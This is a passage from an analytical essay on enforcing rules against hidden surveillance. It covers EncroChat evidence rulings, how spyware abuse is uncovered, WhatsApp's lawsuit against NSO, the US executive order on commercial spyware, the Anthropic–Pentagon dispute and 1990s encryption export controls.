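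The police wanted to use the messages in court, so excluding them could have removed much of the gain from the hack. A Berlin court asked the EU Court of Justice whether German prosecutors had obtained the messages lawfully. In April 2024 that court ruled that a prosecutor could request evidence that another country's police already held, without asking a judge, if national law would allow this in a similar domestic case. It ruled that a country must notify another before intercepting the communications of people there. It also ruled that national courts must disregard evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a major influence on the findings of fact.

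That last condition makes exclusion depend on disclosure, but it leaves national judges to decide how much a defendant needs to know. German courts have disagreed about whether to admit EncroChat messages. Germany's highest criminal court approved their use for serious crimes in 2022, and in November 2024 the Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint from someone convicted with them. In December the Berlin court that had asked the questions refused to use the messages in its own case, but other German courts have continued to admit them.

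An unusual British rule keeps most intercepted communications out of trials, largely to protect intelligence services' methods. In 2021 the Court of Appeal admitted EncroChat messages because the hacking software had copied them from storage on the phones, rather than in transit between them. Thousands of prosecutions across Europe depended on the hack, so judges had a strong practical reason to prefer interpretations that kept the evidence admissible.

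### Freeing the guilty

The main objection to exclusion is that it helps criminals but does nothing for innocent people whom the police searched. The Heritage Foundation's *The "Exclusionary Rule"* (1982) opens with a murder conviction that the Supreme Court reversed because of an illegal search. The harm to the public also has little to do with how badly the police behaved, since a careless mistake may free a murderer while deliberate abuse may spoil only a gambling case. Judges who dislike this result may be less willing to suppress evidence in more serious cases.

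Defenders reply that if the police had obeyed the law, they often wouldn't have found the evidence. On this view, the law on searches itself protects the guilty person, and exclusion only stops the police from getting round it. In other cases the police could have obtained the evidence lawfully. The Cleveland detective could have told the judge about the facial recognition search and explained which door the suspect had used. Exclusion is then a harsh response to a mistake that was easy to avoid, but the police should also find such a mistake easy to learn from.

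Critics such as Rubin would rather make the police pay damages than exclude evidence, according to Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009). Damages can compensate innocent people without freeing anyone. A Florida man is suing over a wrongful arrest that he blames on facial recognition (CBS News, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). But people can't sue over a search they don't know about. US officers are also generally immune unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal, and there may be no earlier cases involving a new technology.

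Journalists exposed the New Orleans alerts although no court had suppressed any evidence, so defenders of exclusion overstate their case when they sometimes call it the only penalty that reaches hidden police conduct. But exclusion has an advantage over damages because it gives defendants and their lawyers a strong reason to look for a hidden search in a case already before a judge. To make use of this, a lawmaker could require police to log every use of a restricted tool, require prosecutors to disclose the log, and exclude evidence from any use that the police left out. People whom the police secretly searched but never charged would still be unlikely to find out.

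## How hidden spyware use comes to light

People sometimes find out that a government has secretly searched their phone, even if nobody charges them with a crime. The best evidence of how this happens comes from cases involving commercial spyware. Governments rarely admit to using it, and the companies that sell it don't name their customers. Villegas Bravo (2025) writes in *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* that nobody is required to tell the victims either. Most of what the public knows comes from forensic laboratories, messaging companies, phone makers, leaks and official inquiries.

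### Who notices, and how much they learn

A few laboratories, such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and Amnesty International's Security Lab, examine the phones of people who suspect an attack. They look for traces that match earlier infections. A match usually shows who made the spyware and roughly when it was on the phone, but not which government used it.

Researchers may be able to guess which government used spyware from its choice of victims. Somebody used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, at least 226 times against staff of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro between June 2020 and November 2021. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks became more frequent just before El Faro was due to publish major investigations. This pattern suggests that NSO's customer had a strong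 interest in Salvadoran politics, but the journalists still had to ask an American court to make NSO identify it.

Victims may not suspect anything for months or years, and a laboratory then takes weeks to investigate an infection. A clean result doesn't rule out infection, because traces can disappear. The number of confirmed victims is therefore a minimum, and it leaves out people who never thought to have their phones checked.

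A messaging company can notice an attack on many users at once, even if none of them suspects anything, and may do so within days if the attack passes through its servers. It can often link the accounts and computers involved to a spyware vendor, but the vendor's system may hide the customer's identity. The company also sees little of what happens on the phone afterwards.

Since 2021, Apple has warned people when it believes that spyware has targeted them. Apple doesn't name the vendor or the customer in these warnings, and it gives little detail about what prompted them, because such detail could help attackers avoid detection. A warning is most useful as a reason to have a laboratory examine the phone. Ewa Wrzosek, a Polish prosecutor, received one in November 2021, and Citizen Lab then found that someone had hacked her phone with Pegasus that summer.

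Leaks can reveal more about who the customers are. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets, in some cases years earlier. The reporters could link many of the numbers to the government that had apparently chosen them. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets. A number's presence on the list didn't prove that anyone had attacked the phone.

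Official inquiries are best placed to identify the customer because they may be able to see contracts and surveillance warrants and question the officials involved. But they usually start only after someone else has exposed the spyware, and they depend on the cooperation of the government under investigation.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO

Pegasus can read a phone's messages, track its location and switch on its microphone and camera. In May 2019 NSO's customers used it against about 1,400 devices by making WhatsApp calls that carried malicious code through WhatsApp's servers. The targets didn't have to do anything for their devices to be infected.

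WhatsApp and Facebook sued NSO that October. NSO argued that it was working for foreign governments and should share their immunity from lawsuits. American courts rejected this argument in 2020 and 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

NSO also resisted handing over Pegasus's source code. It offered some of the code, but only for Israeli citizens to inspect in Israel, and pointed to Israeli restrictions on exporting it. In her *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called this offer "simply impracticable". WhatsApp could show that Pegasus code had passed through its Californian servers 43 times, but without the full source code it could not show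 how the software had chosen those servers. Hamilton therefore treated it as established that NSO had chosen them on purpose.

NSO had other secrets to protect, as Iraq did when it obstructed weapons inspectors. But a court can order a company to disclose something and decide the point against it if it refuses. This makes a lawsuit more powerful than an inspection that its target can obstruct, at least when the court has power over the company. In December 2024, Judge Hamilton found NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

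### A small penalty and a broad injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. In October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, or nine times the compensation. The *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that a higher ratio would require "particularly egregious" conduct. Hamilton thought courts had heard too few cases about illegal smartphone surveillance to decide whether NSO's conduct was that bad.

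NSO's total bill was $4,447,190, or about $3,200 per device. Under the standard formula for fines, ten times the compensation is the right amount if the chance of a penalty is 10%. WhatsApp's lawyers told the court that NSO itself had estimated its violations at up to tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the lawsuit's 1,400 were 7% of them. The compensation also covered only WhatsApp's losses, not the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had attacked. The penalty therefore looks too small, even if the jury's figure was more than the law allowed.

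The injunction that Hamilton issued with the reduced award was probably a greater threat to NSO than the award itself. It permanently forbids the company to develop or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or to create WhatsApp accounts, without WhatsApp's written permission. NSO must also delete any code that depends on the service. The company said that an injunction could "force NSO out of business". It had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but its head of research had testified that trying to get around WhatsApp's security "is our business". An injunction can cost a company far more than a fine, as can the loss of a valuable licence.

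The injunction has two large gaps. It doesn't cover the foreign governments that use Pegasus, because they were not parties to the case. NSO's spokesman welcomed this and said that customers would continue to use its technology, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Hamilton also removed a clause that would have made NSO certify its compliance, so WhatsApp has to find violations itself. NSO's certification might not have been reliable, but a false one would have given WhatsApp another claim to disprove in court.

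NSO has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (No. 25-7380). It is contesting its liability, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). The appeal was still undecided in August 2026, when NSO filed a further reply (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

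### When proof would expose the method of detection

In June 2026 WhatsApp said NSO had broken the injunction and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. WhatsApp had found malicious links and 23 new accounts that it attributed to NSO. Its evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator, who said the accounts had "technical and behavioral signatures" associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld the details because they could help spyware companies avoid detection.

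On 16 October, Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp needed "clear and convincing evidence", and in her view it had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding so much information (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*).

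WhatsApp had detected an attack and thought it had traced it to NSO, but it couldn't prove this without weakening its ability to detect the next one. American prosecutors had the same problem with cell-site simulators. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

WhatsApp won its original case, so Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, overstated the danger when she told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". But that case concerned an attack from years earlier, and explaining how it caught an old attack probably harms a company less than explaining how it catches current ones. If so, a vendor may be punished for its conduct several years ago while little can be proved about its current activity.

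Hamilton's decision is also easy to defend. NSO couldn't properly dispute the claim that it owned the accounts without knowing the basis for it. Defendants in the EncroChat cases made a similar complaint about French secrecy. A court can keep evidence from the public, but NSO's lawyers would normally need to see it, and they might need help from NSO's engineers to answer it. An independent expert reporting to the judge might be a reasonable compromise, though NSO would still have to trust the expert.

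### Official investigations in Europe

A European Parliament inquiry into spyware across the EU reported in 2023. According to Villegas Bravo, governments had not meaningfully acted on its recommendations by May 2025. National investigations in Spain, Italy, Poland and Greece have had mixed results.

In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that spyware had targeted at least 65 people connected with Catalonia's independence movement. The head of Spain's intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that judges had approved the surveillance of 18 of them, and the government dismissed her soon afterwards. The government also announced that spyware had infected the phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the defence minister in 2021.

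Spain could not establish in court who was responsible for the attacks on its ministers, even though the prime minister was among the victims. A judge closed the investigation in 2023 because Israel had not answered requests for help, reopened it in 2024 after France offered new information, and closed it again in January 2026. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) cites an El País report from that month that Israel had blocked the investigation.

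The Italian case began in January 2025, when WhatsApp warned about 90 users in various countries that they had been targets of Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon. They included Francesco Cancellato, an Italian editor, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. In June the Italian parliament's intelligence committee reported that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite, with legal authorisation, against some of the activists. It found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato, and did not explain who had targeted him.

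In Poland, investigators learned much more after a change of government. Citizen Lab had found Pegasus on the phones of several critics of the previous government, including Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's election campaign in 2019. A new government took office in December 2023, and in April 2024 the prosecutor general reported that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Outside laboratories had confirmed only a handful of these cases.

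The most prominent Polish criminal cases have been about how the spyware was funded. Prosecutors accuse former justice ministry officials of improperly buying it with 25 million zloty from a fund for crime victims. The former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, denies wrongdoing and received asylum in Hungary in January 2026. Prosecutors may find an improper payment easier to prove than abuse of the spyware, because a payment leaves records in the ministry's accounts.

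Greek courts have convicted people in the spyware business, but no officials. In 2022 a journalist, Thanasis Koukakis, and an opposition leader, Nikos Androulakis, learned that somebody had targeted them with Predator, spyware sold by the Intellexa group of companies. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned. Greece's data protection authority identified 87 people who had been sent text messages designed to infect their phones. The intelligence service had separately tapped the phones of some of them.

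A Greek prosecutor concluded in 2024 that no state agency had used Predator, and brought charges against only four private individuals. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted all four, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. It sentenced them to prison, with eight years to be served, but suspended the sentences while they appealed. The prosecutor's conclusion may be correct, but it does not explain who wanted to spy on so many Greek politicians, officials and journalists.

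### Why vendors are easier to reach than governments

Laboratories and platforms can often identify a spyware vendor because it reuses software and servers for many customers, so one infected phone can help researchers recognise attacks in several countries. A vendor also has managers, bank accounts and sales to protect, and American courts refused to give the vendor NSO the immunity that its customers might claim. A government agency, by contrast, can classify its records, and the prosecutors who might investigate it work for the same state.

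Individual victims have had less success suing vendors than WhatsApp, an American company with servers in California. American courts have dismissed several victims' lawsuits because the victims, or the events, had too little connection with the place where they sued. A judge dismissed the El Faro journalists' case for the second time on 30 September 2026, and their lawyers plan to appeal. The journalists had used a laboratory's findings to show what happened to their phones, but no court had been willing to make NSO say who had paid for it.

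An official who orders surveillance mostly risks embarrassment if it is exposed years later. By then the agency has read the messages, and the official may have left office. A vendor that expects to sell the same product for ten years has more reason to worry about what a laboratory will find.

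## Procurement rules: refusing to buy a prohibited capability

Spyware vendors sell mainly to governments, so a government can hurt them by refusing to buy. It can do this even if nobody can watch how its agencies use the software, because buying it leaves funding requests, contracts and invoices that an auditor can check years later. The United States also publishes basic details of many contracts online.

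A rule about what a government or firm may buy is a proxy rule with a high *p*, because the purchase is visible even when the use is not. It also burdens innocent people less than most proxy rules do, because it restricts only the buyer. But it doesn't cover other buyers, or tools that an agency builds itself or gets for free.

### Executive Order 14093

The best-known rule of this kind is *Executive Order 14093*, which President Biden signed on 27 March 2023. It bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware operationally if they determine, from credible information, that the spyware poses a significant risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by foreigners.

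Spyware may pose a risk to the US government if foreigners have used it to break into government devices. It may also pose a risk if its vendor keeps customers' data without permission, leaks government information, or is controlled by a foreign government or person spying on the United States. The test for improper use concerns the vendor's other customers. A product may fail this test if a foreign government has used it or another of the vendor's products to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents, or to track Americans without legal safeguards. It may also fail if the vendor supplies governments that the State Department's annual human rights reports credibly describe as systematically repressive.

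A vendor that wants American contracts therefore has a reason to turn away customers who might abuse its product. Suppose it expects to earn 50 from US agencies, and a repressive government offers it a contract worth 10. If there is a 30% chance that abuse will be discovered and the vendor will lose its American business, the expected loss is 15 and it should refuse. At 10%, the expected loss is 5 and it should accept. Although US agencies' purchases are easy to see, the rule's effect on vendors depends on how likely laboratories, messaging companies and spies are to discover what foreign customers do.

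Before buying spyware, an agency has to consult a classified assessment that the Director of National Intelligence updates twice a year, and consider whether the vendor checks its customers. Before the agency uses the spyware, one of six officials must certify that it doesn't pose either risk: the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence, or the head of the CIA or the National Security Agency. The Attorney General may delegate this task to the deputy, but the others may not delegate it. The head of the agency then notifies the president's national security adviser and normally waits seven days.

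If damaging information emerges later, the agency must reconsider and, if necessary, stop. Any of the six officials can waive a prohibition for up to a year in "extraordinary circumstances" if there is no feasible alternative, but must tell the president within 72 hours.

Although titled a prohibition, the order works more like a licence. Each product needs a documented approval, which officials can withdraw. The weakness is that the same department can both apply for approval and grant it. The national security adviser can apparently ask for further discussion during the seven days, but the order contains no explicit power to refuse.

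### What the order leaves out

The order covers only federal agencies, so it does not restrict purchases by state and city police. It also covers only spyware sold as a complete commercial product, which it describes as an "end-to-end software suite". It does not apply to an agency that builds its own spyware, and it probably does not apply to one that buys separate components and assembles them. The order exempts testing, research and the development of countermeasures.

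The order also applies only to remote access, when the agency doesn't physically have the device, so it seems to leave out the tools police use to unlock seized phones. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has set aside $96 million over five years for such tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite. That is 48 times the value of the agency's only known spyware contract. The owner of a seized phone at least knows that something has happened, which is a reasonable ground for treating remote spyware more strictly.

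The order's risk tests don't cover misuse by the American agency itself. An official could truthfully certify a product from a careful vendor, and agents could then use it against protesters. The Constitution and the wiretap law are supposed to prevent that, but they depend mostly on someone finding out. The order won't help with this, because agencies send their notices and annual reports to the White House and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order doesn't require them to tell Congress, the public or the people whose phones they search.

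### The Paragon contract

ICE tested the order within two years. On 30 September 2024 it signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon, the Israeli maker of Graphite, without inviting other bids. By the end of October, civil liberties groups had objected to the Secretary of Homeland Security in EPIC's *Coalition Letter to DHS* (2024). They knew the vendor, the price and the date, but the public record didn't show which product ICE had bought.

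The White House wanted to check whether the contract complied with the order, and ICE told Paragon to stop work in October. Late that year an American investment firm, AE Industrial Partners, bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, a US cybersecurity company. ICE revived the contract in August 2025. The sale may have made it easier to argue that no foreign government controlled the vendor, although Paragon still does its research and development in Israel. ICE has not published its reasoning.

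The sale did not change the test for improper use. By August 2025 the use of Graphite against activists in Italy was public, which counted against Paragon. But the order also requires officials to consider whether a vendor has cancelled contracts that create such risks, which could count in its favour. Paragon said it had ended its Italian contracts after the authorities there declined its help in finding out whether anyone had used Graphite against a journalist, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). A certifying official could have weighed these facts either way.

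Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked about Graphite in October 2025. Todd Lyons, ICE's acting head, replied in a letter dated 1 April 2026. He confirmed that he had approved "procurement and operational use" of tools against drug traffickers who use encrypted messaging, and wrote that he had personally certified "the specific tool" under the 2023 order (ICE, 2026).

Only six officials can certify spyware, and Lyons was not one of them. The Secretary of Homeland Security is, but could not delegate that authority. ICE doesn't seem to have followed the order's procedure, unless the Secretary signed a separate, unpublished certification. The letter contains the evidence for this, but the order gives outsiders no obvious way to act on it.

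### A certified tool and a closed contract

Lyons's letter didn't name Graphite or Paragon. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) treated the letter as the first sign that ICE was using Graphite. CyberScoop's *House Dems decry confirmed ICE usage of Paragon spyware* (2026) reported it as confirmation, while noting the omission. But a federal procurement website showed that ICE had closed the Paragon contract on 20 January, more than two months before the letter. In May, the Department of Homeland Security told NPR that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or the company that acquired it.

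All of these statements can be true. Lyons may have certified Graphite while the contract was open and described that decision in a reply sent after the contract closed. He may have been writing about a different vendor's spyware. Or ICE may get Graphite through a third party, and so have no contract with Paragon to disclose. The order also covers third-party use, so this would not exempt ICE from the risk tests, but it would make the arrangement much harder for outsiders to find.

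The first explanation is the simplest, since the letter was answering members of Congress who had asked about Graphite. It fits less well with Lyons's promise that any use "will comply" with the Constitution, which seems to refer to a tool ICE still had. The department refused to tell NPR whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools or had another spyware vendor, so the public record doesn't settle the matter.

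On 23 July 2026 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the department, asked in a letter how many times ICE had used Graphite, against whom, and under what authority. He also asked for the reports that the order requires agencies to send to the White House (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026). His staff had been requesting a briefing since December without getting a substantive answer. A senator in the minority usually can't force an agency to hand over such records.

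Journalists have sued for records. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE found 673 relevant pages and at first released 77, most of them heavily redacted. ICE had given the vendor, Paragon, a chance to request redactions. One unredacted passage describes a Paragon team that helps customers by "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution". The product was meant to be hard to detect, and the public learned of the sale from an entry in a purchasing database. That entry gave outsiders enough information to ask questions, but two years later they still didn't know whether ICE had hacked any phones.

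### Effects on the spyware market

The order was also meant to discourage the trade in abusive spyware, but the best public data don't suggest that the trade has shrunk. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a project of the Atlantic Council think tank, lists 561 entities in 46 countries that were involved in the market between 1992 and 2024. The first edition, which ran to 2023, listed 435 in 42 countries. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, with all 20 new investors investing in 2024, and the United States overtook Israel as the country with the most investors in the sample.

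These figures can't show that the order failed, let alone that it caused the growth. An "entity" may be a person, an investor or a supplier, and only four of the 130 additions were spyware vendors. The list also grew partly because the researchers discovered older companies, including Mexican resellers in business since at least 2011. The count of investors leaves out how much each invested, so 20 small new investors might matter less than one large old one.

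Even a perfect count of American investors would not show the order's effect on investment, because nobody knows how many would have invested without it. The United States also imposed sanctions and visa bans on parts of the industry in the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one measure. The order itself restricts only what agencies use and does not limit investment. It may even have attracted investment, since a vendor that the US government is allowed to buy from is presumably worth more than one it isn't.

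Graham and colleagues think that American money undermines American policy. Uren (2025), in *Good News*, concludes instead that investors who depend on Washington's approval give it more control over vendors. Paragon reportedly asked for a list of countries it could sell Graphite to without the United States objecting, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the list had about 35 countries. Uren expects sensible investors to insist that vendors be careful, because sanctions could wipe out much of an investment in one that misbehaved.

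Some investors seem less worried than Uren expects. Graham and colleagues report that an American company invested in the Israeli spyware maker Candiru in early 2025, although Candiru had been on a US trade blacklist since 2021. The investor may have hoped to reform Candiru and get it off the list, but the blacklisting evidently did not deter the investment.

Uren's argument also requires the government to use its leverage, which Uren doubted the Trump administration cared enough to do. When ICE revived the contract after the Italian scandal, other vendors could have concluded that they might keep their American business despite abuse by one customer, or that cutting off that customer would be enough to keep it. These two lessons would affect very differently how carefully a vendor chooses its customers in the first place.

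Private investment may at least make vendors more visible. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that REDLattice announced plans in September 2026 to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange. A listed company has to publish regular financial reports, and its shareholders can press it to change. REDLattice and Paragon had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June, up 29%. ICE's $2 million contract was less than 1% of that, so losing it would hardly have hurt the company, but losing the approval of the US government as a whole might have hurt it seriously.

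### Buying through intermediaries

A rule against buying from a particular vendor is easy to check only if the vendor's name is on the contract. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) examines the intermediaries who often stand between spyware makers and the governments that use their products. Brokers mostly trade in components, such as a newly discovered flaw in a phone's software. Resellers repackage whole products, sometimes under a new name and with training and technical support included.

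Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from the Intellexa group, which sold Predator. An Intellexa reseller sold the product to a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands, and the broker dealt with Bangladesh. An auditor who saw only the last contract would have found a payment to a broker. In Mexico, resellers of NSO's Pegasus wrote vague and misleading contracts that concealed the product and its maker.

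The American order's definition of commercial spyware includes products that reach an agency through a third party, and it applies to anyone who resells, brokers or rebrands them. An official who knowingly buys Graphite under another name is still bound by the risk tests. But a journalist who searches the contracts database for "Paragon" won't find the purchase, and an official who doesn't ask where the product came from may certify the wrong company in good faith.

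Much of what researchers know about intermediaries comes from leaked documents and anonymous interviews, so they can't say how common these arrangements are. Roberts and colleagues still consider intermediaries a good place to regulate, because so many sales depend on them. A government could require sellers to name the product's original developer and everyone who has handled it since. A reseller could lie, but it would have to do so in a signed document, and proving the lie would be much easier than proving what someone did with the spyware.

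### Chinese open-weight models

Similar rules for AI face the further problem that some of the most useful models are free. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that the chairmen consider this a security risk and recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

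A procurement rule is enforceable because purchases are visible, but a company can download an open-weight model without paying the developer or signing a contract with it. If the government hires a software firm, for example, their contract wouldn't normally show which model the firm's programmers used, and the finished code may not show it either.

Federal agencies could regain some of that visibility by requiring contractors to certify which models they use and to keep records. A contractor with other federal work could lose that work if it filed a false certificate, like the licensee in the earlier example. Its employees would also know which model it was running, and any of them could report a false certificate. But honest mistakes would be common, because a supplier may not tell the contractor that its product is built on a Chinese model. The rule would also leave companies free to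 use the same models for everything except government work.

The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, that favours acting early, before contractors have built their systems around a model and have a strong reason not to look closely at where it came from.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Sellers can also try to restrict buyers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the uses Anthropic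 wanted to rule out, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports.

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Department of War chose not to wind down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

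Government lawyers later described a much narrower rule. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* summarises their position that the designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department, or even from using it, under a general licence, as a tool to write software for a military system. The narrower rule may have been sensible, because the department would have struggled to find out which contractors' programmers had used Claude.

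The department had relied on two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the courts have reached different results on them. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation (Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had sufficient grounds to regard the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive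 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The department's defenders can argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But the government is a very large customer, and if it can blacklist a supplier after a dispute over contract terms, other suppliers will be more reluctant to ask for limits. Smaller suppliers, which have less money for lawyers, might not ask at all.

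### What a supplier can see on a closed network

Even if the department had accepted Anthropic's limits, Anthropic might have been unable to tell whether the department was keeping to them. Armed forces do much of their secret work on networks that aren't connected to the public internet. If a copy of a model runs on such a network, its supplier doesn't receive the requests unless the customer shares them.

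The supplier would still know which version it had delivered, what the customer paid and which faults the customer's staff reported. If the price depended on volume, the supplier would also know roughly how much the customer used the model. But it couldn't tell from this whether the customer was using the model to summarise fuel deliveries or to sort through Americans' messages, much as an internet provider can't read the traffic of a customer who encrypts everything. A developer that sets use limits in an open-weight model's licence would have the same difficulty checking whether users kept to them.

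A contract could give the supplier a right to inspect the customer's logs. But a log of military requests may reveal targets, plans and sources, so the armed forces have the same reason to refuse inspectors that governments had in arms-control talks. A government inspector could see the secrets, but would work for the side that made the promise. One possible compromise is for an official outside the department to check a sample of the logs and tell the supplier only whether there had been a breach.

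The supplier can also train the model before delivery to refuse certain requests. This works without any connection to the supplier, but the model has to recognise a forbidden use from the request. A user who asks it to pick out suspicious messages needn't mention that the senders are American. A model that identifies vehicles in a photograph may have no information about whether a person will check the answer before a weapon fires. Refusals would probably stop careless users and some who were openly breaking the rules, but not users who worded their requests carefully.

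A promise in the contract could still give military lawyers and officers grounds to object to a forbidden use, as a law can. The department strongly resisted terms that ruled out only things it said it didn't plan to do, which is weak evidence that it expected the terms to matter. It may also have objected on principle to letting a supplier set contract conditions, or worried that the model would refuse an order at a bad moment.

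## Encryption: export licences, weakened products and bans on use

Governments tried to restrict encryption long before they argued about AI, and the results are fairly well known. No government can directly enforce a ban on only the criminal use of encryption, because an observer can't tell criminal use from lawful use without the key or a way around the encryption.

Even a ban on all strong encryption would miss people who hide their use of it. Someone can encrypt a message with a forbidden program and then send it through a permitted one. The traffic looks lawful from outside, and the police will find the inner layer only if they can decrypt the outer one. Governments have therefore regulated what is easier to see, such as what companies export, how they design their products and which services people connect to.

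### American export licences

In the early 1990s the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. Americans could use any encryption within the country, but a company needed a State Department licence to export a product that kept messages secret. Software that only checked passwords or confirmed who had sent a message was generally exempt.

Approval depended largely on the length of the key. From 1992, mass-market programs could get approval quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and more than a trillion times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

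Officials could check a product's key length before it went on sale, and the limit had a large effect on ordinary software. Netscape offered its web browser, the leading one at the time, with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. Many Americans also used the weaker version because it was easier to get. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, compromised by using 64-bit keys in the international version of its Notes program and attaching 24 of the bits in a form that only the US government could read. This left the government only 40 bits to guess, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

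Determined users could get better encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the export law, then closed the case without charges. Prosecutors didn't explain the decision, but someone else had put the program online, which would have made it hard to prove that Zimmermann had exported it. Supporters later exported a newer version as printed books, which needed no licence, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

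Foreign companies were also free to sell strong encryption, because American export licensing did not apply to them. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. At least 167 of the products used strong methods.

The US government relaxed the rules in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive export list. It also let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with a spare key for the authorities, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and people could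 put encryption source code online if they notified the government.

The policy partly worked. It kept strong encryption out of many default products for most of a decade, which probably helped intelligence agencies, since most people never change the default. But the people who did change it probably included many of those whose messages the agencies most wanted to read. The weak versions also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make about 8% of the million most popular websites use export-grade keys, which the sites still supported for compatibility with old software.

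### The Bernstein case

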